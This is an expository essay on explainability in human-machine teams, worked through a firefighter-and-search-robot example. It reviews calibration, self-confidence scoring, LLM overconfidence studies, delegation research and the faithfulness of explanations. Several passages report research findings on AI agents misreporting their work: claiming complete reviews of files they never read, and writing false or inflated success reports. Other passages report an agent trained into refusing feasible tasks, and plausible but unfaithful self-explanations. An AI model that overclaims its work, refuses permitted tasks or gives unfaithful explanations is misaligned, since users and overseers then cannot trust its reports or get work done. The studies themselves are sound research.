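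A clearer explanation of the agent's purpose might have eased some of the worry about surveillance, since, according to the study, the agent collected and stored data much as the company's email and chat systems did. But users who disliked the coaching seem to have understood the agent's coaching role well enough. They objected to a machine having that role, and a better explanation of it would not have addressed that objection.

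### Whether the machine has to explain its purpose

The robot doesn't have to explain its purpose or role itself. A purpose usually stays the same from one fire to the next, so a manual can state it. Lyons expects people to learn much of the intentional and analytical models through training on the system, and the division of labour by practising with the robot. A commander could tell the firefighter most of what they need to know in half a minute: "It was built for mapping. Today it looks for victims and you open the doors. It leaves to recharge at 20%."

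How well this approach works depends on who supplies the information. In *Designing for Bi-Directional Transparency in Human-AI-Robot-Teaming*, Holder, Huang and colleagues follow a system from design through sales and training to daily use. They warn that sales staff may raise unrealistic expectations, and that the vendor's trainers often use data perfected for demonstrations. They recommend training people with data from their own site and letting them see the system fail before they rely on it. A firefighter who has seen only the sales demonstration might never learn that the robot was originally a surveyor's tool.

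Information can also fail to pass from the person who configures a machine to those who work with it. Team Agent could privately message only people on a list that each team controlled, yet one user complained that nobody on the team had agreed to such messages. A line in the agent's first message about who had authorised it and how to stop it would have given that user the information when they needed it.

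Having the machine itself explain its role is most useful when that role changes during the work. If a second firefighter arrives and takes over the upper floor, the morning's briefing is out of date. The robot should report that it now covers only the ground floor, unless the commander has already told everyone. Someone who missed the briefing should also be able to ask the robot what its job is. Both require a current record of assignments, which is much simpler to build than an account of how a neural network chose a route.

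A machine's statement about its role can still be wrong. One Team Agent user said they had told the agent to respond less often. It agreed, but the user could not see where the instruction had gone in its memory. A shared list of standing instructions would have let the team check.

### When the machine serves someone outside the team

Machines have only the purposes people give them, and Lee and See treat the designer's purpose as the relevant one. The designer's interests may differ from those of the person working beside the machine. Suppose the robot's manufacturer still collects floor plans to improve its mapping software, and the robot pauses for two seconds at each doorway to get a cleaner scan. Over 30 doorways, these pauses add a minute to the search. The firefighter may also misread a pause as a sign that the robot has detected someone.

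In this case the firefighter needs to know about the outside purpose to interpret the robot's behaviour. If the robot sent its ordinary search data to the manufacturer after the fire, this would not affect their coordination, though the firefighter and the building's occupants might still object on privacy grounds.

The robot is a poor source for this information because the manufacturer controls what it reports. The fire service could use the contract to require the manufacturer to disclose it, then compare search times with data collection on and off. That depends on the buyer asking the right questions, and Holder and colleagues note that sellers may focus on the paying customer and neglect the system's users.

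Serving an employer is less suspicious in itself. Lyons and colleagues expect a human-machine team to take its broad objectives from its parent organisation, as the firefighter already does. Team Agent had two purposes of this kind. Its developers built it to help teams and to experiment with how such agents should behave. All members signed a consent agreement before the agent joined their team, yet one still felt it had been "thrust upon us".

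The conflict is greater in Lyons's human state model. A robot that measures a firefighter's fatigue can offer to take over part of the search, but the fire service could use the same measurements to decide who is fit for duty. A firefighter who suspects this has a reason to hide their exhaustion or take off the sensor, and would then lose the robot's help. The robot can tell the firefighter who receives the data, but only the fire service can promise not to use it against them.

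## Understanding what the machine can and cannot do

Five researchers defined explainability for Sonalysts, and two of them defined it as knowing the machine's capabilities and limitations. This covers several kinds of knowledge, and a partner can have one without the others.

| What a partner may need to know | What the firefighter would know |
|---|---|
| Which tasks the machine can attempt | The robot can search a room but cannot open a jammed door |
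| How reliable it is overall | It finds about three victims in four |
| How reliable it is here and now | It will probably do worse in this room, which is full of smoke |
| How it tends to fail | It misses people who are there, but rarely reports people who are not |

An explanation of a single decision may not tell people what a machine can and cannot do. A search robot could truthfully say, "I chose room 5 because it was the nearest unsearched room," and still miss half the victims there. Its reasons reveal a limit only when that limit affected the choice, as when it reports that a room is too hot for it. If the robot sees badly in smoke but ignores smoke when it picks a room, its reasons won't mention this weakness.

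### What it is worth to know a limit

Suppose the fire service sends in a cheaper robot, with an ordinary camera instead of a thermal one. Half the rooms are smoky. When a room contains a victim, the robot finds them 95% of the time if the air is clear and 60% if it is smoky. The firefighter, who searches partly by touch, finds them 80% of the time in both. They have time to search each room only once.

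A firefighter who knows only that the robot finds 77.5% of victims on average has no reason to leave any room to it. They search every room themselves, and the team finds 80% of the victims. If they also know that the robot finds fewer victims in smoke, they can give it the clear rooms and search the smoky ones themselves. The team then finds 87.5% of the victims, the average of the robot's 95% in clear rooms and the firefighter's 80% in smoky ones, and the firefighter has half as many rooms to search.

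This split requires somebody to recognise which rooms are smoky. Suppose the robot does this, but mistakes a fifth of the smoky rooms for clear ones and searches them itself. Out of 100 rooms with victims, it finds 47.5 people in the 50 clear rooms and 6 in the 10 smoky rooms it misjudged. The firefighter finds 32 in the remaining 40. Together they find 85.5%, two percentage points fewer than with a perfect split. The robot would have to misjudge three-quarters of the smoky rooms before the team did no better than the firefighter alone.

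A machine's estimate of its own limits is therefore useful even when it is rough. But the average doesn't show the harm to anyone in those ten misjudged rooms, who has a 60% chance of being found instead of 80%.

### How people learn where a machine fails

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) call the division between the cases a machine gets right and those it gets wrong its *error boundary*. Formally, it is a function that takes an input and the machine's answer and returns whether the answer is correct. A partner's mental model of the boundary is a guess at this function, often based on different information from the machine's. For example, the firefighter may judge smoke by eye while the robot has only pixel values.

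Bansal and colleagues studied how people learn such a boundary in a computer game. Workers recruited online decided whether objects on an assembly line were defective, with advice from an AI called Marvin. They earned 4 cents for accepting correct advice and lost 16 cents for accepting wrong advice. They could also press a button that gave the right answer but earned nothing. At those stakes, accepting Marvin's advice pays only if it is right more than 80% of the time. The game chose at random which objects were defective, so workers could do well only by learning when Marvin failed.

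Most workers learned gradually from mistakes. In one version of the game, Marvin was wrong about every small circle. One worker first learned to distrust small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones and began to distrust those too. The worker took about 45 rounds to realise that colour was irrelevant.

Workers learning this boundary scored lower when two separate rules described Marvin's errors ("red squares and small circles") than when one did, and when the objects had more visible features. They also struggled when the rule was unreliable. If Marvin was sometimes right about objects that fitted the rule but never wrong about the others, workers still improved with practice. When Marvin could also be wrong about objects outside the rule, their share of correct decisions stayed close to 50%.

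Bansal and colleagues conclude that two systems with the same accuracy can produce different team scores, and that developers should sometimes accept a slightly less accurate model if its errors are easier to learn. For example, a firefighter can remember that a robot misses people in smoke, but could not predict when it would miss people if it missed the same number at random.

Learning a machine's limits would be harder in a fire than it was in the game, where workers found out after every round whether they had decided correctly. The analysis also left out the lowest-scoring quarter of workers. A firefighter who accepts "room empty" may never learn that it was wrong. Firefighters therefore need to learn the robot's limits in training or from someone who has tested it.

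### Calibration and how to measure it

A machine can also estimate how likely it is to succeed at a task, which is called self-assessment. An estimate made before the task helps a team decide who should do it, and one made during the task can prompt a partner to step in. An estimate made afterward indicates whether somebody should check the work.

An estimate is *calibrated* if it matches how often the machine succeeds. If *p̂* is the machine's stated probability of success, calibration requires that, for every value *p*,

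P(success | *p̂* = *p*) = *p*

The robot should succeed in 60% of the rooms where it reports a 60% chance of success. This standard applies to the robot's estimates, whereas calibrated trust concerns the partner's reliance on the robot.

The simplest measure of miscalibration is *overconfidence*, the average estimate minus the actual success rate. Overestimates and underestimates can cancel out, so researchers also use the *expected calibration error*. They group similar estimates, take the gap between average estimate and success rate in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. The *Brier score* is the average squared error,

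(1/*N*) Σ (*p̂ᵢ* − *yᵢ*)²

where *yᵢ* is 1 if attempt *i* succeeded and 0 if it failed. Lower is better for both.

None of these measures shows directly whether the machine can tell its likely successes from its likely failures, which is called *discrimination*. The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The cheaper robot might report its chances in any of these ways:

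| Robot's estimate | Calibration error | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 77.5% in every room | 0 | 0.174 | 0.50 |
| 95% in clear rooms, 60% in smoky ones | 0 | 0.144 | 0.75 |
| 99% in clear rooms, 90% in smoky ones | 0.17 | 0.190 | 0.75 |

A robot that reports 77.5% everywhere is perfectly calibrated across the building, but its estimate doesn't help the team divide up the rooms. The robot that reports 99% and 90% is badly overconfident. A firefighter who trusted those figures would assign it every room, since even 90% beats the firefighter's own 80%, and the team would find only 77.5% of the victims. But its estimates still distinguish clear rooms from smoky ones, so a firefighter who has learned in training that "90%" really means 60% can use them to make the best split.

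### Machine self-confidence, step by step

Robots that plan by simulating the future can calculate an estimate from those simulations. *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) describes a method called factorized machine self-confidence. An earlier paper on the method, *Factorized Machine Self-Confidence for Decision-Making Agents* (2018), aimed to automate an expert designer's judgement of where a system's approximations are likely to fail.

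The method scores five factors:

- *Outcome assessment*: whether the likely results meet the required standard
- *Solver quality*: whether the shortcuts in the robot's planning are good enough for this task
- *Model validity*: whether events match what the robot's model of the world predicts
- *Alignment with the user's intent*: whether the robot has interpreted its instructions correctly
- *Past experience*: how similar tasks went before

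Israelsen and colleagues give detailed calculations only for outcome assessment and solver quality. The following example shows how outcome assessment works for a robot that has ten minutes to search a floor.

1. Someone chooses a measure of success *z* and a minimum standard *z*\*. Here *z* is the number of minutes to spare, and *z*\* is 0.
2. The robot simulates the task many times with its own plan and its own model of the building. Suppose it finishes with 4 minutes to spare in 60% of the runs and overruns by 3 minutes in the rest.
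3. It averages the gains above the standard over all runs, counting failures as zero: *U* = 0.6 × 4 = 2.4.
4. It averages the shortfalls in the same way: *L* = 0.4 × 3 = 1.2.
5. It converts the ratio of gains to shortfalls into a score between −1 and 1. In the basic version, the score is (*U* − *L*) ÷ (*U* + *L*), which gives 1.2 ÷ 3.6, or about 0.33.

A score of 1 means every simulated run beat the standard, −1 means every run missed it, and 0 means gains and shortfalls balance.

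The score is not a probability. In one of the paper's examples, the result is equally likely to be 25 above the standard or 5 below it, so the machine fails half the time but scores about 0.67. The score can also hide rare disasters, as Israelsen and colleagues acknowledge. If the robot finished with a minute to spare in 99% of runs but overran by 49.5 minutes in the other 1%, perhaps because it became trapped, it would again score 0.33. A firefighter would want to know which of these two robots they were working with. Israelsen and colleagues suggest variants that could help, including separate scores for different outcomes.

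A low score can reflect a hard task rather than a badly designed machine. The paper's main example is a delivery vehicle that has to reach its destination before a pursuer catches it. On one road network, even the best possible plan scored below zero, because the pursuer caught the vehicle slightly more often than not. Networks with more escape routes gave higher scores. A partner who gets a low score from a robot may therefore need to change the task instead of the robot.

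All these simulations run on the machine's own model. If the model of the building contains no smoke, the robot will simulate thousands of successful searches and report high confidence.

### Whether language-model agents can predict their own success

Agents built on language models usually have no simulator, so researchers ask them for a probability. The answers are mostly too high.

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025), models estimated their chances on 1,140 programming tasks before attempting them. Every model overestimated its success rate, though most predicted better than chance which tasks they would solve. The researchers then offered models nine contracts in sequence, each paying $1 for success and costing $1 for failure. They chose tasks so that a model could solve about half of them, and accepting every contract would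 therefore earn nothing on average.

Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept only about half the contracts, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly as many as before and roughly broke even. Sonnet had become more cautious without getting better at identifying the tasks it could do. The models' decisions were approximately rational given their own estimates, so the bad ones came mainly from the inflated estimates.

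Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, asked for estimates before, during and after 100 harder programming tasks. A separate agent running on the same model made the estimate, and it could read the files but not run any tests. After the work was finished, the average estimates and actual success rates were:

| Model | Estimated success | Actual success |
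|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

Seeing the finished work did not help the models judge whether they had succeeded. All three were slightly better at telling successes from failures before the task than after it, although none of these differences was statistically significant. Kaddour and colleagues suspect that a model becomes more confident when its solution looks plausible. Estimates mostly fell during the task, but by about the same amount whether the agent was going to succeed or fail. Three-quarters of the way through, Opus 4.5 put its chance of success at 17%, well below its estimate after finishing. A partner who heard such low estimates over the radio would learn very little about whether to step in.

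Telling the model to look for bugs before giving an estimate reduced overconfidence. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the calibration error fell from 0.42 to 0.30, but only because the model lowered its estimates for good and bad work alike. Correcting its original estimates statistically, using past results, cut the error to 0.01, but discrimination between good and bad work remained close to chance. Like the robot that reports 77.5% everywhere, the corrected model would be accurate on average but give its partner little idea of which work to check.

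Newer models also overestimate their own performance. *AgentTime* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overestimated their scores on programming tasks by an average of 20 percentage points. GPT-5.6 Sol also consistently overestimated its scores, sometimes predicting one in the mid-90s for work that scored below 50%. In *Blind Spots* (2026), every model tested was overconfident by 13 to 41 points before starting command-line tasks, and small models were further off than the best large one.

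Asking a model how well it will do on a whole type of task works poorly too. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) reports that when models rated their own skill from a description of the task, the ratings were comparatively unreliable predictors of performance. Performance varied widely even among tasks drawn from the same data, so success at one was weak evidence of success at another.

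### Admitting a limit or an unfinished job

Noticing a limit is of little use to a partner unless the machine acts on it. In *Agentic Self-Awareness*, Chen, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) gave an agent running on GPT-5.5 computer tasks that were impossible as stated, such as recovering eleven records when only five had ever existed. The agent identified the obstacle in 54 of 64 tasks (84.4%), but it stopped without inventing a result and gave the correct reason in only 26 (40.6%).

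The study distinguishes what the task permits from what the agent can do, and this distinction also matters for the robot in the corridor. Nobody can search a room through a bricked-up doorway, but if the door is only jammed, the robot has reached its own limit and should call the firefighter.

Revising the instructions and software around the model raised the proper-response rate to 93.8% on the tasks used to choose the revisions. In a second setting, customer service, rewarding only justified refusals made the agent no better at stopping when it should on new tasks, and cut its success on possible tasks from 59.4% to 28.1%. A robot trained this way would keep refusing to search rooms it could have searched.

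Agents also often fail to mention work they have left undone. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models to review sets of files and report how they had scoped the review. The tasks were feasible, and the prompts put no pressure on the agents to hide anything. Smyth and colleagues counted a file as read if a single line unique to it had reached the model. Even by this lenient standard, agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the final report either claimed a complete review or omitted the gap. This share ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file.

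This also happens in ordinary use. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examined 435 reports that agents wrote for real software developers and found at least one false or unsupported claim about the work in 37.24% of them. It also classified 339 such claims that agents admitted to after a user objected, and 69.3% of these overstated success. In one case, an agent reported that it had repaired a database, but its repair routine discarded every instruction it was meant to run. The user discovered that the repair had failed after restarting the server and getting the same errors.

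The firefighter would face a similar problem if a robot reported "ground floor searched" after looking into only seven of nine rooms. The robot's ability to find people in smoke would not help anyone in the other two. This kind of failure is easier to fix than overconfidence because a record of the work already exists. Yang and colleagues built a detector that compares an agent's report with the log of what it did. The detector scored 93% on a measure that combines missed errors and false alarms, about 13 points higher than the same model scored when just asked to look for unfaithful claims. A program could similarly check the robot's report against its recorded path.

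### How people decide what to hand over

A partner decides whether to delegate based on what they believe about the machine, and those beliefs may differ from both its estimates and its record. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 people worked on grammar, travel planning and questions about images with a simulated AI whose accuracy differed between the tasks. For each item, they either accepted the AI's answer or acted independently.

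People's beliefs about the AI's accuracy were the main influence on whether they accepted its answers, and these beliefs carried over to the next task. Someone who ended one task rating the AI 10 points higher began the next rating it 3 to 4 points higher, even though the kind of work was different. People then adjusted their beliefs to the new task about half as fast as they would have under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs in light of evidence.

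Suppose the firefighter has seen the cheaper robot find 19 of 20 dummies in clear rooms and expects the same 95% in smoke. In training, the robot finds only 12 of 20 in smoky rooms. If the firefighter gave all 40 results equal weight, their estimate would fall to 77.5%, low enough that they would search the smoky rooms themselves. A firefighter who lowers the estimate by only half as much still expects about 86% and leaves those rooms to the robot. Telling firefighters at the start that smoke is a separate case would work better than waiting for them to notice.

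People are also slow to withdraw authority in competition. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) ran a trivia tournament in which 23 experienced players formed teams and picked from 16 AI agents. An agent could answer some questions on its own, and a wrong answer could lose the team points and shut it out of the question. Teams could prevent this by muting the agent. In one round, an agent answered "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence when the correct answer was Christ, and its team muted it immediately.

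Teams made 73% of their muting decisions too late, 18% too early and 9% at the best moment, compared with a strategy that knew all the questions in advance. Some lateness was inevitable because teams couldn't foresee the questions, and eight of the nine teams still gained from muting. The agents' stated confidence was little help on the questions that teams discussed together. When people and AI disagreed, choosing an answer by the AI's confidence was close to guessing.

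People also consider more than competence when deciding what to delegate. *Delegating or Doing?* (2026) describes an earlier framework in which motivation, difficulty, risk and trust influence willingness to delegate. Trust had the strongest link to people's preferences. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), 289 American adults considered everyday and work tasks that an AI agent might do for them. They wanted more automation where they trusted the agent or had already used AI for that task, and less where they expected to lose personal fulfilment. Many were happy for the agent to do most of the work if a person kept oversight or the final decision. Their answers concerned hypothetical situations, and someone in a burning building has less opportunity to supervise.

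### When the machine cannot tell

The cheaper robot performs worst in smoky rooms that it judges to be clear. It uses the same camera to search the room and to judge whether the air is clear, so one poor image can spoil both. Uniform grey smoke may look like a bare grey wall on camera. The robot then reports with high confidence that the room is empty, without detecting a problem.

The main difficulty with self-assessment is that a machine outside its competence may lack the information it would need to recognise this. The National Academies committee calls for displays that help people see when such an AI is at or near its limits, even though the AI cannot detect this itself.

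Israelsen and colleagues doubt that designers can list every assumption a machine makes and have it check each one. A sophisticated robot relies on a very large number of assumptions, and checking them all could take more computing than the task itself. Designers also cannot know in advance which assumptions will matter. A broken assumption may only change the odds of success, so the robot can fail a check and still find the victim.

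A second opinion from a similar machine may not help either. Kaddour and colleagues had three models predict, before any work began, whether their attempts would succeed. All three made the same prediction on 87% of tasks, but only 13% of those unanimous predictions were correct.

A human partner is useful because people and robots fail in different ways. The firefighter can usually see that a room is smoky, even if the robot cannot. If the firefighter knows that the robot works poorly in smoke, they can look at each room and decide who should take it, without the robot having to assess itself. This works only for limits that somebody has already discovered and that the firefighter can recognise on the spot.

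People discover such limits through outside testing. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) proposes that developers test a system on different groups of cases and give users short descriptions of how it performs on each, such as "Finds 95% of people in clear rooms and 60% in smoky ones." Establishing these rates takes many trials. If the robot succeeds in 12 of 20 smoky rooms, its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 39% to 78%, which barely shows that it is worse than a firefighter who succeeds 80% of the time. Testing only in clear rooms would not have revealed the problem.

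*Novelty detection* is meant to catch conditions that nobody tested. The machine compares what it observes with what it expected and raises an alarm if they differ too much. If the robot's wheels should have carried it three metres but its camera shows that it moved one, something is wrong, even if the robot can't identify the cause. The model-validity factor in machine self-confidence is based on the same comparison, though Israelsen and colleagues leave calculating that factor to future work.

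Alarms of this kind are hard to set. Suppose 2% of rooms are unlike anything in testing, and the detector catches 90% of those but also gives a false alarm in 10% of ordinary rooms. In 1,000 rooms it would raise 18 justified alarms and 98 false ones, and a busy firefighter would soon ignore it. The detector also misses failures that look normal. A glass partition looks like an ordinary wall to the original robot's thermal camera, so the detector raises no alarm about the person behind it.

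### When the machine changes

A person's knowledge of a machine's limits can suddenly become outdated. The National Academies committee points out that manufacturers can update AI systems remotely with little notice to the operator, and that systems that learn can change without any update. Bansal and colleagues cite their earlier finding that an update that makes an AI more accurate can make the team perform worse if it introduces errors in cases where people had learned to trust the AI.

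Suppose an update raises the cheaper robot's success rate in smoky rooms from 60% to 90% but lowers it in clear rooms from 95% to 75%. Its average rises from 77.5% to 82.5%, so the manufacturer could fairly advertise an improvement. But a firefighter who hasn't heard about the change still gives it the clear rooms and takes the smoky ones. The team's success rate drops from 87.5% to 77.5%, which is lower than the firefighter's would be without the robot.

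With a notice, the two could swap rooms and reach 85%. The notice has to describe the change in terms of what the partner already believed, for example "Now better than you in smoke, worse than you in clear rooms". "Software updated" or the new average would not be enough to prompt the swap. The committee suggests research along these lines, using people's prior understanding as the benchmark.

Bansal and colleagues also want developers to avoid new errors in cases the old version handled correctly. Following that advice would have ruled out this update, or at least delayed it until the robot could keep its 95% in clear rooms.

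A robot that learns from every fire is harder to deal with because there is no single moment to send a notice. The fire service could test it in the same set of rooms every month and announce any result that would change how the team divides the work. Between tests, the firefighter would rely on a description of an earlier version of the robot.

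## Whether an explanation must be true of the machine's own reasoning

A firefighter who knows the robot's latest test results can still be misled about a single decision. Suppose the tracked robot turns away from room 4 and reports "Too hot." The room is hot, but the robot turned away only because of the noise. Hot rooms in its training fires were nearly always also loud, and its neural network learned to turn away from noise. A separate program sends "Too hot" whenever the robot leaves a room unsearched, because the designers assumed that heat would be the reason.

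This explanation is *plausible*, meaning people find it convincing, but not *faithful*, because it misreports the process that produced the behaviour. "Too loud" would be faithful, but a firefighter would probably take it for a malfunction. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, warn that researchers often confuse the two properties. They argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by how good an explanation sounds, since anyone who already understood the model would not need the explanation.

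They also want researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, because every explanation leaves out some of the process. "Too loud" omits how loud the room was and for how long, but it is far closer to the truth than "Too hot".

### Where the explanation comes from

Some machines generate explanations from the same mechanism that chooses their actions. A belief-desire-intention agent, for example, explains its route using the same stored beliefs it used to choose it. This connection makes faithfulness likely, but Jacovi and Goldberg think developers should still have to demonstrate it. They cite attention, the weights that some networks give to different words in a text. Researchers treated these weights as a ready-made explanation until later studies questioned whether they reflected the network's reasoning.

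Developers can also train a second, simpler model to copy the machine's behaviour. Given the temperature of each room in the training fires and the robot's response, this model might produce the rule "turns away from hot rooms". The copy's *fidelity* is the share of the robot's decisions that it reproduces. If the robot was in fact responding to noise, and heat and noise went together in 98 of 100 rooms, the rule would have a fidelity of 98% and still name the wrong cause. Anyone who treats fidelity as proof of faithfulness assumes that two models that make the same decisions reason the same way.

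A language model can explain its reasoning in a *chain of thought*, written before the answer, or in a justification written afterwards. The chain of thought is more likely to be faithful because the model draws on it when writing the answer, whereas a later justification cannot have influenced the decision. The model has also learned from human writing what a good reason sounds like, which helps it make either kind of explanation plausible, whether or not the explanation is faithful.

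### The argument that prediction is enough

A partner coordinates with the robot by anticipating what it will do. If the explanation "Too hot" lets the firefighter predict which rooms the robot will skip, the firefighter can plan the search around them. On this view, it doesn't matter to the team whether heat or noise actually caused the network's decision.

Jacovi and Goldberg describe an imaginary system that explains its answers by highlighting parts of a text. It highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users trust the answers with better-looking explanations and so make better decisions, even though the highlighting reveals nothing about how the system reached its answers. Jacovi and Goldberg take this to show that users' success is not evidence that an explanation is faithful to the system's reasoning. Someone who cares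 only about the team's results could reply that these users had all the explanation they needed.

The robot's explanation, "Too hot," works equally well as long as new fires resemble the training fires. A firefighter who expects the robot to skip hot rooms and search cool ones will be right about 98 rooms in 100. Now suppose the team enters a factory where machinery is still running, and 30 of 100 rooms are cool but loud. The robot turns away from all 30 and reports "Too hot" each time. The firefighter's predictions are right for at most 70 rooms. Worse, a firefighter who believes the reports will stay out of those 30 rooms, which a person could safely search.

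The opposite mistake could kill the firefighter. A fire that has used up most of the oxygen in a closed room may be quiet but extremely hot. The robot would drive towards it, and a firefighter who believes that the robot avoids heat might follow.

Someone who judges explanations by how well they predict can answer that "Too hot" predicts badly in the factory, and that the right standard is accurate prediction in every condition the team might meet. That position is consistent, but nobody can test the robot in every building. Before the factory fire, the heat explanation had predicted the robot's behavior nearly perfectly. The best reason to reject it would have been evidence of what was causing that behavior, which engineers could have obtained by disconnecting the robot's microphone or, with more difficulty, by examining its network.

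A faithful explanation does not guarantee good predictions either, though it gives the partner a better basis for predicting what the robot will do in new conditions. "Too loud" could be the true reason for every turn the robot has made so far, and the network might still respond differently to a siren at a pitch it has never encountered.

### Counterfactual simulatability

Researchers can test an explanation outside the case it was given for without examining the machine's internals. *Counterfactual simulatability* is how well an explanation lets someone predict the machine's behaviour in altered versions of the original case. For the robot, a question might be:

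> The robot turned away from room 4 and reported "Too hot." Room 9 is cool, but a generator is running inside. Will the robot search room 9?

A partner who believes the report will wrongly answer yes, whereas hearing "Too loud" would have led them to the correct answer, no.

To score an explanation, researchers compare the accuracy of predictions made with it and without it. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, divide the improvement by the largest improvement possible:

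normalised gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

Suppose a partner answers 20 questions about the robot and gets 12 right without an explanation and 15 with one. Accuracy rises from 0.60 to 0.75, so the normalised gain is 0.15 ÷ 0.40, or 0.375. The explanation has removed three-eighths of the errors. A negative score would mean the explanation made predictions worse.

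This is a stricter test than predicting the robot's next move in a familiar fire, provided the questions are well chosen. If the questions covered only rooms that were both hot and loud, or neither, "Too hot" would seem an excellent explanation. Mayne and colleagues go slightly too far in treating the score as a measure of faithfulness itself, because an explanation can name the wrong cause and still predict well on every question the researchers asked.

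### People misreport their reasons too

Human teammates do not always give faithful explanations. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people may have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements and choices. *What We Don't Know About Shopping, Reading, Watching TV and Judging People* summarises their best-known evidence, an experiment in a mall. Researchers pretending to conduct a consumer survey asked passers-by to evaluate four pairs of nylon stockings. The pairs were identical, but the passers-by thought they were different. People tended to prefer the pair on the far right, choosing it about four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when asked for their reasons, and people rejected the idea when the researchers suggested it.

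Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people answer such questions from general ideas about what causes a choice, rather than from memory of how they made it. These answers are therefore right when the real cause is noticeable and seems sensible. The quality of a pair of stockings seems a sensible reason to prefer it, unlike its position on a table.

Listeners may be unable to tell whether an explanation reflects the speaker's actual reasoning. In experiments on "choice blindness", researchers secretly swap the option a person chose for the one they rejected, and many people then explain a choice they never made. Johansson et al. (2006), in *How Something Can Be Said About Telling More Than We Can Know*, compared the wording of these explanations with explanations of real choices and found very few differences.

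Critics have disputed what the stocking experiment shows. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that the usual sceptical readings misidentify what introspection is supposed to detect. *Stranger than Fiction* considers several ways a shopper might have arrived at her answer. She might have perceived the right-hand pair as brighter because of its position, in which case "It was the brightest" was her real reason, although it rested on a false belief. Or she might have heard "why" as a request to justify her choice and never tried to identify its cause.

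If a faulty sensor registers a cool room as hot and the robot turns away because of that reading, the explanation "Too hot" is faithful to the robot's reasoning but false about the room. The firefighter needs to know about both unfaithful explanations and false readings, but a better explanation can correct only unfaithfulness. Correcting a false reading requires a better sensor or a second look.

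The most direct evidence against Nisbett and Wilson comes from five studies with 1,144 people. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) reports them. In some studies, participants made 100 choices between pairs of homes described by nine attributes, such as size and nearby traffic, and then reported how much each attribute had mattered to them. The researchers compared these reports with weights estimated from the choices. The average correlation was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes, and 0.57 in a study of films. Other people, who saw all of a participant's choices and earned money for accuracy, described that participant's decision process less accurately than the participant did. This suggests that participants were not simply inferring their reasons from their own behaviour.

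About half the participants in the studies of homes relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report, but the correlations remained high when those participants were excluded. A more important difference from the stocking study is that every attribute was on the screen and obviously relevant. People may accurately report what they deliberately weighed and still miss an influence they would never suspect. *Testing the construct validity of competing measurement approaches to probed mind-wandering reports* quotes a passage in which Nisbett and Wilson accept that people know their own plans better than observers do. By that standard, a colleague's statement that they are going to room 5 deserves more confidence than their explanation of why.

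Whether it is a double standard to expect more of machines is largely a question about responsibility, but there is also a practical difference between human and machine partners in a fire. People share many ideas about what influences other people, so a colleague who guesses at their own motives will often be right. But few firefighters would guess that noise makes a robot abandon a room. An explanation modelled on human reasons is most likely to mislead when people would not expect the real cause of the machine's behaviour.

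### How well language models describe themselves

Mayne and colleagues tested self-explanations from 18 language models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. For example, a model might receive a description of a patient, decide whether the patient had heart disease and explain its answer. A second language model then predicted what the first would decide about a patient who differed in one or two features. The test used 7,000 such pairs of cases from seven datasets on subjects such as health, business and ethics.

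Every model's explanations improved the predictions, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, or a normalised gain of 11% to 37%. Mayne and colleagues then replaced each explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. The normalised gain was 1.7 to 4.3 points higher with the models' own explanations, which suggests that these contain some information about the model that an outside model lacks. But the replacements still provided around nine-tenths of the benefit, so another capable model could have supplied most of the useful information from the case and the answer.

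Between about 6% and 15% of the explanations were misleading enough that all five predicting models got the next case wrong. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, and explained that it would not take active measures when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve, contrary to that principle, so the men died in both versions. Explanations were least useful in moral dilemmas like this one, with an average normalised gain of 6%, compared with 43% for diabetes cases.

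The predictors in that study were language models, and people seem to benefit less from explanations. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked 28 volunteers to predict GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions. One type of question changed a key term in an original question, such as asking whether a cheetah could outrun a sports car instead of a car. Volunteers predicted GPT-4's answer to the changed question before and after reading its explanation of its original answer. Their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%, or 14 more correct predictions out of 700, while their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5.

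Hong and Roth describe the gain in accuracy as modest and still conclude that explanations help people. The rise in confidence is more worrying, because it was far larger than the gain in accuracy could justify. Some explanations also led people away from correct predictions. One volunteer read an explanation that compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs, and inferred that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous. A newer model might give better explanations, but more fluent explanations could also raise confidence further.

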